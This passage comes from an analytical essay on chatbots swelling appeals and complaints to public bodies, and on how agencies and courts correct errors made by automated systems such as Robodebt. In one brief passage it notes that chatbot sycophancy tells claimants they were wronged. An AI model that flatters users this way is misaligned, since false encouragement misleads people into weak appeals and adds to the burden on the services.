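People used to spend an evening writing an appeal, or find a relative with time to write it for them. A chatbot can now write one in minutes for anyone who asks. As a result, some people who would not have appealed before will now do so, some with good cases and some with bad ones, and the agency has to read all of their appeals.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls this problem *agentic flooding*, in which AI use causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, straining the service. The word "agentic" refers to AI agents, which can act for a person with some independence, but in almost all the cases the paper found, a person got text from a chatbot and filed it by hand.

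### From 2,288 services to 84

Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts, in each of 12 countries. Google's Gemini models listed 2,288 services where AI might be driving up demand, and a human check cut the list to 2,210. The models then looked for evidence on each service, and another model, instructed to be sceptical, recommended keeping or dropping it. Schmitz reviewed the recommendations, most of which were to drop the service, and followed 98% of them.

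To be included, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make it easier to use, evidence of a matching change in demand, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. In total, 84 services in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions, and the third condition excluded the most services. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. In one German case, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

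These cases can't prove that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that they do. They collected only apparent examples of flooding, so they can't say how common it is. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the plotted increases began before ChatGPT was released. They argue that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials with growing queues all read the same news, and since about 2023 AI has probably been the first explanation to occur to them. The evidence that AI has made letters longer is stronger than the evidence that it has made them more numerous, because an official can see that a letter is enormous and cites cases that don't exist, but can't tell from it whether the sender would have written without AI.

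The services that look most exposed are those where a successful submission is worth a lot of money or obliges the agency to do a lot of work, and where the difficulty of submitting one has until now kept people away. Examples include court claims, tax returns, and the objections to property valuations that Dutch owners send their municipalities. A cap on submissions, such as one tax return a year, limits the damage.

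Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. Claimants there now contest refusals of valuable claims more often, though Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. Some of the strain may come from people claiming what they were already legally entitled to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on past take-up, so it would be short of money if everyone entitled to a benefit claimed it.

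### What the caseloads show

Courts and ombudsmen count their cases, so their records are a more reliable guide to case numbers. The first figure in the table comes from the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The figure for Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman comes from Beyond the Vote's summary of its letter to MPs, *Letter from Paula Sussex, PHSO Ombudsman and Chair* (2026). Its comment on AI comes from evidence published by the UK Parliament. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* covers disputes with employers. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) examines claims that a public body acted unlawfully. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports on complaints about banks and other financial firms.

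| Body | Rise in cases | What officials or judges said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman, 2025 | 54% | Partly responsible, because chatbots recommend the office |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, 2025–26 | 25% | Drives demand, as its casework shows |
| Employment tribunals, over a year | 39% | Adds to the volume and complexity of submissions |
| Administrative Court of England and Wales, first half of 2026, against the 2025 rate | 44% | The judge in charge suspects that people without lawyers are using it |
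| Australian Financial Complaints Authority, first quarter of 2026 | 23% | Consumers are using it more, sometimes with irrelevant or inaccurate results |

(Guy and Tomlinson put the rise in judicial review at 36%, but the counts they give, 2,630 claims in six months after 3,647 in the whole of 2025, make it 44%.)

The opinions in the last column are not very settled. The introduction to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* describes record demand from people who feel let down by public services and doesn't mention AI. Employment judges have called the evidence that AI makes claims more complex anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The English local government ombudsman's newsletter, *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), reports that complaints rose by 33%, with increases in every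 service area. One failing service can't explain such a broad rise, but the spread of chatbots or a general loss of patience with public services could explain it equally well.

Judicial review is the most surprising entry because it is technical and costs more to start than most complaints. Guy and Tomlinson think it would be striking if AI had made a real difference even there. They also point out that the recent numbers look less unusual when compared with those from the mid-2010s, before AI chatbots were widely available.

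The European Ombudsman's figures provide limited evidence about the quality of the extra cases. The office handled 1,226 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 but opened only 77 more inquiries. That is about 6 inquiries for every 100 additional complaints, compared with about 18 per 100 complaints in 2024. Some of the shortfall may reflect a lack of staff, but the office has also been trying to reduce complaints about matters outside its remit, so the chatbots were probably sending it many people it couldn't help. Even so, inquiries rose by 19%, and some of the people behind the additional inquiries may never have heard of the office before.

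AI-written appeals also take longer to read. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) reports that in a small sample of cases at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, where Harris is chief operating officer, AI appeared to have written or heavily shaped up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments. In the worst cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, many of them wrong. Local government lawyers say that most complaints to British councils are now ten times as long as before, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Guardian. But Harris writes that long AI complaints are not yet a major operational issue for financial firms, and Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate.

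### Cheaper voice

The same offices also see benefits. Harris reports that AI helps some vulnerable people, and people who struggle with English or writing, explain what happened to them, and that clear submissions help the service identify the main issue in a case sooner. The question is whether this help changes outcomes.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1.1 million complaints Americans made about firms through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, between 2015 and 2024. The firm decides whether to offer money or other relief. The researchers ran every complaint through an AI detector and counted it as AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. The AI-written share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Firms gave relief for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those people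 apparently wrote themselves.

People who use AI may have different complaints from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for something that affected the use of AI but not the strength of the case. They used two features of the complainant's postal area, the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. Neither had predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which is some reason to think that they affected it afterwards only through AI. The researchers estimate from this that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. They acknowledge that the estimate could be off if AI brought in new complainants with different kinds of cases.

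Their experiments avoid that problem. They took real complaints and had ChatGPT make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. In three experiments, 1,010 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher in two of the experiments. In the third, where the edited and unedited texts were equally long, the gain was 0.17. The raters in two of the three experiments had worked in finance.

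Studies of lawyers and other representatives never changed only the wording, so this is much better evidence that presentation sways people as well as machines. The effect is larger than it sounds. In a pilot study, other participants rated genuine complaints written before ChatGPT was released, and those that had won money scored only about half a point higher than those that had not. The effect of better editing was therefore between a third and three fifths of that difference. However, the raters had no money at stake, and a firm's own staff may be harder to impress.

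None of this shows whether the additional winners deserved to win. If a firm would compensate the polished version of a complaint and refuse the rough one, one of those decisions is wrong, but nobody checked which. A complainant who used to lose because of her English may now get what she was owed.

### Does the gap narrow or move?

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer". They estimate that, other things equal, people who used AI were slightly less likely than others to have won relief without it. That is evidence about who used AI, but it doesn't establish who gained most from it. The figures also come from the first 16 months after ChatGPT's release, when a polished complaint still stood out. If handlers judge each complaint separately, the gain can last even after everyone has a chatbot. If they compare complaints or have a fixed sum to award, the advantages of people with chatbots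 will cancel out, and people without them will fall further behind.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used a different method on complaints to the same bureau and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates than in other areas (19.9% against 17.4%), which reverses the usual pattern for new technology. The urban-rural gap followed the usual pattern, with 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. These figures are averages for areas, so the people who used AI in an area with few graduates may have been its graduates.

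The largest inequalities in the records of human appeals came from who appealed at all, and AI could do a great deal to reduce them. The claimant with no nephew can ask a chatbot whether the refusal of her claim looks wrong. It may tell her that a specialist's measurement would help, or suggest the argument about the purpose of the distance test, which she might never have thought of. That would narrow the gap in the facts and reasons claimants present, as well as in how well they write.

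It may also mislead her. European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints* reports that the Belgian Pensions Ombudsman has begun to receive complaints from people whose chatbot told them one thing and the pension service another. Sycophancy makes this worse, because the chatbot will tell her that she has been wronged, whereas a good welfare adviser sometimes tells a client not to appeal.

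Better tools matter more when there is an opponent. In the contests run by Suttle and Lillis, GPT-5.1 usually beat GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, by a wide margin. Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable agents cost money, so an employee with a free chatbot might face an employer whose lawyers use the best system available and know what to ask it. A benefits claimant usually has no opponent, so a second-rate chatbot may be good enough to explain what happens after she has walked 60 metres. AI therefore seems more likely to narrow the gap in disputes like hers, and to shift it to a gap between better and worse tools in disputes between two parties.

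### Influence costs

In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts set out a theory of what happens in firms when people know they can sway a decision. A manager with discretion needs information from employees, who care what the manager decides. The employees therefore spend time lobbying, building up their own case and slanting what they report instead of working. *Influence costs* are the resulting losses, including bad decisions and wasted time.

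An organisation may therefore gain by limiting its own discretion. Suppose an airline must decide which of its cabin crew will fly to Paris. The choice matters a great deal to the crew but hardly at all to the airline, so the airline may do best to assign the route by seniority and refuse to discuss it. Some assignments will be worse than a thoughtful manager would have made, but nobody will spend time campaigning for the route. Discretion is worthwhile only if it improves decisions enough to justify the campaigning it encourages.

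The airline can be indifferent to who goes to Paris because the choice has little to do with its purpose. A benefits agency exists to pay the people who qualify, so a wrong refusal is a failure of its purpose. The agency may not see it that way, because reading appeals uses up its budget and a claimant's lost benefit does not. If it counts only its own costs, it will limit its discretion too soon. The theory also doesn't rule out all movability, because people trying to influence a decision sometimes produce information that the decision-maker needs, such as a specialist's report.

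Chatbots shift nearly all the work of an appeal onto the official who has to check it. In the firm, lobbying takes the lobbyist's time, which limits how much of it there is. A claimant with a chatbot spends a few minutes, while the official has to check 200 pages of case law. The effort of writing also used to keep out some weak appeals, since few people give up an evening to a case they think is hopeless. But it was a poor filter for disability claims, because it stopped tired and ill people as well as undeserving ones.

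### When more appeals mean more errors

We can work out how much the filter mattered from the earlier example, in which 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose chatbots raise the appeal rate from 20% to 60% among people wrongly refused, and from 1% to 30% among people rightly refused. Reviewers still reverse 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them. The result depends on how many correct refusals they also reverse.

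| | Few appeals, as before | AI-written appeals, 10% of right refusals reversed | AI-written appeals, 25% of right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the wrongly refused | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Appeals from the rightly refused | 90 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 820 | 460 | 460 |
| Right refusals reversed | 9 | 270 | 675 |
| Total errors | 829 | 730 | 1,135 |

Without any appeals, the agency would make 1,000 errors. With firm reviewers, the flood of appeals reduces the total to 730, the lowest in the table. With softer reviewers, the total rises to 1,135, which is worse than hearing no appeals at all. The overturn rate would again be misleading, because it is higher with softer reviewers (37%) than with firm ones (25%), even though the agency makes more errors.

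The break-even point follows from the earlier notation, with *e* for the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* and *r* for how often the wrongly and rightly refused appeal, and *p* and *q* for how often they win. Appeals reduce the number of errors as long as

*q* < (*e* × *w* × *p*) ÷ [(1 − *e*) × *r*]

Here that is (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3), or 20%. When appeals were few, there was no such limit. Reviewers could have granted all 290 appeals without reading them and still left only 890 errors, because so few people with bad cases appealed. An authority that granted every appeal was then only a little worse than a careful one, so persuadability starts to matter only once appeals are easy to write.

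A modest presentation effect can offset much of the benefit. If AI-written prose added 6.9 percentage points to every appellant's chance of success, as Shin and colleagues estimate for consumer complaints, the firm reviewers would reverse 96.9% of the wrong refusals and 16.9% of the right ones. They would then leave about 875 errors, more than before the surge in appeals. The estimate doesn't come from benefit appeals, so this only illustrates the scale.

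Forged evidence could raise *q* much further. Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* that Britain's Upper Tribunal has seen convincing bank statements, residence cards and birth certificates that turned out not to be genuine. In many of the appeals, the Home Office had never received the documents, so it couldn't test them. The tribunal didn't say that AI had produced every one, and it stressed that proper use of AI can help people without lawyers. But forgery threatens the appeals that an authority ought to accept most readily, those that supply a fact. According to Schmitz and colleagues, Brazil has a similar problem with AI-generated medical certificates in disability benefit claims.

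The result depends heavily on *r*. If only 10% of people who were rightly refused appealed, the break-even point would be 60%, and even quite gullible reviewers would do more good than harm. A chatbot that told people when they had no case would therefore improve the system more than one that wrote excellent appeals.

The calculation counts every error equally, and many people wouldn't. If wrongly refusing a disabled person a benefit is twice as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, the break-even point doubles to 40%, and the softer reviewers are worth having after all. For a platform deciding whether to restore posts that incite violence, a wrongful reversal might be the worse mistake, and if it is twice as bad, the break-even point falls to 10%. The calculation also leaves out the work of hearing 3,300 appeals instead of 290. The 600 people with good cases would wait in the same queue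 as everyone else.

### Whom each limit deters

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made submission harder in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods. Whether a limit also improves decisions depends on whom it deters. The break-even point rises only if the limit deters a larger share of the people who were rightly refused than of those who were wrongly refused.

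| Response | Whom it deters | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for everyone | People who are poor, or right but unsure | Anyone with money or a large sum at stake |
| Fee for paid representatives | Representatives with weak or low-value cases | People who use a chatbot themselves |
| Web form only | People without internet access or confidence online | Anyone who can copy and paste |
| Word limit | People with complicated cases who find it hard to summarise | People with chatbots, which shorten text in seconds |
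| More staff | Nobody, unless the queue grows anyway | Everyone |
| AI triage | Nobody from filing, though unusual cases may get less attention | Anyone whose text suits the model |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. A flat fee sorts people by wealth and confidence at least as much as by the strength of their cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's charge on professional representatives had less of this problem, because it fell on businesses that could assess how strong their cases were and got most of the money back when they won. But it doesn't apply to consumers who write their own complaints with a chatbot. In many places, the law also forbids agencies to charge people for applying for welfare.

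Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental information, has combined several limits on appeals. The office already charged €50 for each one, and in April 2026 it stopped accepting them by email, leaving a web form or the post. Internal messages in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) show that staff disagreed about whether this would work. One pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form. Another hoped the form's word limit would help, but wanted exceptions for people who were not "tech savvy". A colleague gave a better reason for the form, saying it helps officials find the argument more quickly and makes them less likely to miss it.

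A word limit is better used to protect the reader's attention than to test who deserves to be heard. Any authority can read only so much. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings an unlimited audience (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But a person writing without help may need three pages to say what a chatbot can fit into one, so a strict limit could favour the people whose AI-written letters prompted it.

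Some offices have asked people to write differently. Ireland's Office of the Information Commissioner says in its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* that a clear and simple description of events in the person's own words is most useful. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman gives similar advice in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026). This advice doesn't deter anyone with a good case, but it works only on people who read it.

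Hiring more staff is the fairest response and usually the slowest. The British Treasury has paid for more caseworkers at the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman to handle the 25% rise. Without enough caseworkers, an office has to ration its attention in some other way. The Ombudsman now chooses its cases partly by their public value, and Beyond the Vote's *The work and performance of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) summarises a concern that it might accept a complaint one month and reject an identical one in another because it had fewer staff. A queue also deters people, and the first to give up are likely to be those who can't manage without the money while they wait.

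Governments in the dataset chose AI triage more often than any other response, and it is the only one that could keep up with chatbot-written appeals at little cost. Wiltshire Council in England is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to 凤凰网. The European Ombudsman is also exploring AI summaries of long documents, but rules out letting AI decide anything. A summary can still decide a case in practice if the official reads nothing else. If it leaves out the claimant's afternoons in bed, the official will probably refuse her again, and she will have no way of knowing that no one read her explanation.

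## When should a complaint change the rule as well as the case?

An official who misreads a form usually harms one claimant, but software repeats its mistake for every claimant with the same relevant details. Suppose a programmer enters the mobility benefit's 50-metre limit as 50 yards, which is about 46 metres. The system will then refuse people who can walk 48 metres but no farther, although they qualify. If one of them appeals, a reviewer will see that 48 is less than 50 and award her the benefit, but the program will keep refusing claimants like her until someone corrects the limit.

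Some automated errors affect only one person, such as the false entry in Catherine Taylor's background check. But a fault in a rule, a score's list of features or a model's instructions affects everyone in the same position.

A tribunal can replace an agency's decision with its own, but the ruling usually binds the agency only in that case. An ombudsman can examine how an agency handles thousands of cases, sometimes without waiting for a complaint, but can normally only recommend changes. People challenged Australia's Robodebt scheme through both routes for years, and neither stopped it.

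### How Robodebt worked

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services therefore estimated fortnightly earnings by *income averaging*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to explain. Anyone who could not show that their reports were right received a demand for repayment.

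Suppose a casual worker earned $13,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights when she was not claiming benefits. In the other 13 she had no work, truthfully reported no income and received $500 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified version of the real income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
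| Benefit due for each of those fortnights | $500 | $300 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $2,600 |

A 10% recovery fee could raise the demand to $2,860, though she owed nothing. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns a steady wage all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year seldom do.

The department had compared welfare and tax records since 2004, but its officers had investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They could require employers to supply pay records. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department expected the new system to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for records, so people had to find payslips up to six or seven years old, even though the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two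 years.

People could get a Robodebt debt changed if they had the right documents. Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a security guard, Mr S, whose debt the system calculated as $3,777.43. He had confirmed the tax office's income figure online because it was correct for the year, without realising that the system would spread it evenly across the year. After he supplied more detail about his earnings, the department cut the debt to zero. It also cut a woman's debt of $5,874.53 to zero, but neither correction changed how the system treated anyone else.

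The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts in the five months to March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The department had sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people in 2016 alone. The two periods only partly overlap, but so few complaints could not have covered most of the false debts.

### Winning one case at a time

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal's first tier questioned averaging, and about 114 in which the tier accepted it. The argument against averaging therefore succeeded nearly four times in five, but there was only about one decision for every thousand people in the scheme.

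The most important decision came in March 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove anyone had been overpaid. He told the department to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He had also asked it several questions of law, but it ignored two of them and did not attend the hearing.

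The department's lawyers found no error in Carney's ruling, so the department did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions and the second tier usually did, so not appealing kept the reasoning unpublished. In 2018 a lawyer advised against contesting another loss because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department did not tell other claimants, or the tribunal members who heard their cases, about its defeats. Its official in charge of appeals admitted that she had never read Carney's decision (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

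An authority can protect a bad rule by giving way to the few people who challenge it. Each concession ends a dispute that might have produced a ruling with wider effect, and the person who receives it has little reason to continue. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within a week. This helped her, but the government then tried to stop the court from ruling on income averaging at all.

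The department was right that tribunal members disagreed. Their decisions did not bind one another, and an agency cannot rewrite its rules whenever it loses a case. But the department could have appealed to get an authoritative answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court's view that the government could have spared people the hardship by either following the tribunal's decisions or appealing to a court.

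### What the Ombudsman fixed

An ombudsman should have been better placed to see that these cases had the same fault. Glenn opened an investigation without waiting for one decisive complaint, examined the system's rules and reported in April 2017. He found that the first letters left out the compliance helpline's number and did not explain averaging properly. He persuaded the department to stop adding the recovery fee automatically in some cases, and recommended more help with old evidence and a full evaluation before any expansion.

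Glenn also asked how many debts were likely to be too high. The department had done no modelling, and he suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including debts of people who had never responded. This was the right check, but the same report called the system accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". A system that assumes equal pay every fortnight can calculate without error and still produce the wrong debt, and a claimant's failure to reply is not evidence of what she earned.

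According to the report, about 20% of the people the new system contacted were found to have no debt, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Glenn found this reassuring, but it should have caused more alarm. Officers had previously chosen the most suspicious cases, while the new system examined far more people, including many with less suspicious records, so it should have cleared a larger share of them. Because it didn't, many innocent people may have failed to clear their names.

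The report's largest omission concerned the law. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that averaging did not comply with it. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the investigation.

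Deception is only part of the explanation, as the Royal Commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to get its own legal advice, refer the question of legality elsewhere or use its powers to compel documents that were obviously missing. In 2019 the office drafted a section about the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after the department's secretary objected. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations from 2017, all of which the department had accepted. Those recommendations had made an unlawful scheme easier to use, and ministers cited the 2017 report to defend the scheme.

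### How the scheme ended

A second court challenge, by Deanna Amato, and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General made averaging impossible to defend. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019 and conceded Amato's case that month. It later cancelled the debts that depended on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

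Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Kyrou, the judge who led the old one, explains that the new body must publish decisions with significant implications, can compel agencies to attend, and can refer important questions to a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. He is confident that these powers would have exposed Robodebt by 2017. They would certainly have made Carney's decision harder to hide, but Kyrou concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

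Agencies can also disagree with a tribunal. In August 2024, a decision by the old tribunal cast doubt on the Department of Social Services' reading of the law. In October, the month the new tribunal opened, the department announced that it would still use that reading to review another group of debts. The department may have been right about the law, but claimants again faced a rule that an agency had kept after a tribunal questioned it.

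### When the courts uphold the rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, the highest court hearing benefits appeals sided with the tax authority for years. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which benefit claims its staff should check. The worst financial harm came from the repayments the authority then demanded, rather than from the model itself, under a strict reading of the law that courts and officials called "all or nothing".

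Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. Suppose a year's care cost €10,000, of which the state paid €8,000, and a mother could prove only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the strict reading, she was entitled to no benefit and had to repay the full €8,000. If the authority had paid 80% of the €9,500 she could account for, she would have owed €400.

Some district judges tried to soften the rule, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld it until October 2019. An appeal could succeed if a parent found the missing receipt, but parents who argued that the penalty was disproportionate usually lost, and each defeat made the next more likely. The court later acknowledged that it had enforced the rule too strictly for too long. Publishing decisions and binding the agency to follow them, two obvious remedies for Robodebt, would have made little difference here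 because the precedents themselves supported the strict rule.

The Dutch National Ombudsman had reported on the affair in August 2017, after investigating the treatment of 232 families who used one childminding agency and whose benefits the authority had stopped on suspicion of fraud. The Ombudsman found the treatment unfair and recommended apologies and compensation. The report helped to establish that something had gone badly wrong, but it dealt more with how these families were treated than with the repayment rule that was ruining others. The families waited more than two years for compensation.

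Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept investigating. In 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of the law, and in 2020 parliament gave the authority more room to make exceptions for hardship. That December, a parliamentary committee condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice and criticised judges as well as officials and ministers. The government resigned in January 2021. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, including parents who had never appealed.

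### Four days in August

In England in 2020, a protest changed the rule within days. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award grades. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most larger groups, Ofqual's algorithm used the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier attainment, to set how many of each grade to award, then assigned the grades in rank order. An outstanding pupil might therefore miss out on a top grade because the school had rarely produced them.

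Ofqual gave teachers' estimates more weight in small groups, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools had more small groups, and their share of top A-level grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools. When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Pupils could not appeal against their ranking. The government had promised appeals based on practice exams, but that plan broke down in confusion over the weekend. Protesters gathered outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave every pupil the higher of the algorithm's grade and the teacher's.

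This looks like correction in one important respect, because the pupils were objecting to the same feature of the rule, that their school's history limited their own result, and the remedy covered everyone, including those who had not protested. Individual appeals would have left out pupils who had nobody to help them, and the schools best at preparing appeals might have gained most.

But a good objection to an algorithm doesn't prove that the proposed replacement is better. With teachers' grades, 38% of A-level entries in England received an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019 and 28% under the algorithm. Pupils had lost months of teaching, so it is very unlikely that they had improved that much. Earlier research by the economist Gill Wyness had found that about three quarters of university applicants received predictions that were too high, and that among high achievers, poorer pupils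 received less generous predictions than richer ones. (Teachers make those predictions for a different purpose, so the comparison is imperfect.)

Ofqual's later analysis found no evidence that either the algorithm's grades or the final ones were systematically biased against disadvantaged pupils. But the analysis compared groups, so it cannot show which pupils got the right grade. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the algorithm often gave pupils a different grade from the one they had earned. Nobody sat the 2020 exams, so there is no way to establish which set of grades contained more individual errors.

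The new rule also suited the people who could protest, because none of them lost a grade. Others bore much of the burden. Pupils whose teachers had estimated strictly competed against pupils whose teachers had been generous, universities had to find room for more students than they had planned, and applicants from other years competed against inflated grades. The protesters were right that the algorithm needed to change, but the remedy's generosity probably owed more to political pressure than to evidence about what pupils had learned.

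The speed of each government's response shows capture more clearly. Robodebt lasted four years and the A-level algorithm's grades lasted four days, although Robodebt affected more people and the objection to it was at least as strong. Pupils all got their results on the same morning, knew what their teachers thought of them and had parents whom politicians wanted to please. Welfare claimants received letters separately, often about years long past, and many were ashamed to talk about them. A government that changes its rules only under collective pressure will correct mistakes fastest for people who can organise.

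### Exceptions, rules and closed cases

Whether to change the rule depends more on why an appeal succeeded than on how many people complained. If a claimant wins because a specialist measured her at 30 metres, the agency need only correct her record, but if she wins because the software uses yards, it has to correct the software. Officials can write the reason in a sentence without the claimant's name and search their records for anyone else it would cover. Yaojun's unusual combination of diet and blood disorder may cover almost nobody else, so an exception is enough. The argument about the distance test's purpose would cover many claimants, so an agency that accepts it once should change its instructions to staff.

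Factual mistakes can reveal a faulty rule too. One missing payslip is an individual problem, but when thousands of people lack payslips from six years ago, the problem is the rule that requires them. When the cause is unclear, a reviewer can check other decisions of the same kind. If 50 randomly chosen cases contain no similar error, the true error rate is probably below 6%. If 20 contain one, the agency should stop making such decisions until it has found the cause, even if none of those 20 people has appealed.

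Changing a rule doesn't always mean reopening old cases. If legislators raise the mobility limit from 50 metres to 75 next year, this year's refusals were still correct when the agency made them. But if the agency never had the legal power to make a decision, people who did not appeal have the same claim to a remedy as those who did. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) therefore declared a whole class of Robodebt decisions invalid. The Dutch repayments are a harder case because the authority had followed the highest court's reading at the time. But the law's words had not changed when the court adopted a fairer reading, and the families had lost the money through no fault of their own.

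Reopening cases can take less work than it sounds. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, 820 of the 9,811 still standing were wrong, so reviewing them all would mean reading about 12 files to find each error. Suppose that one faulty rule caused 600 of those errors, and the system's records show that it decided 800 of the refusals. Reviewing those 800 would find an error in three files out of four. Because an automated system applies the same rule to every case it covers, a faulty rule affects many people, but they are also easier to find if the agency recorded which rule decided each case.

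There are reasons to leave some decisions alone. People the agency overpaid by mistake may have spent the money in good faith, so a review that helps those who were wrongly refused need not take it back. A family that should have got a flat five years ago can't have it now if another family lives there, though the agency can offer the next one or pay compensation. Finality is also a reason, but a weak one when the institution hid the evidence. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million and thought Robodebt looked more like a blunder than a conspiracy. After the Royal Commission uncovered the legal advice and what officials had done with it, the court set that settlement aside and approved a new one with $475 million in compensation.

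People had to register by May 2026 to get the new money, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and Dutch parents also had to apply for theirs. An application makes sense when only the victim knows how much harm an error did, for example to her health. But an agency that knows whom it charged and how much they paid can return the money without being asked. If it waits for a form, people who missed the first letter are likely to miss the second too.

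## What does the law require?

The law might give a person who challenges an automated refusal any of four things: a chance to state her case, a reviewer with power to change the decision, reasons for the decision, or human involvement. Getting one doesn't guarantee the others. A human reviewer may have no power to change anything, and a language model could read her letter, reverse the refusal and explain why without any human involvement. Few laws specify how much her argument should count once somebody has to consider it.

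### A chance to speak

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and two old tax cases settle who gets a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), Denver had charged landowners for paving a street, dividing the cost according to how much it thought each plot had benefited. The city accepted written objections but held no hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

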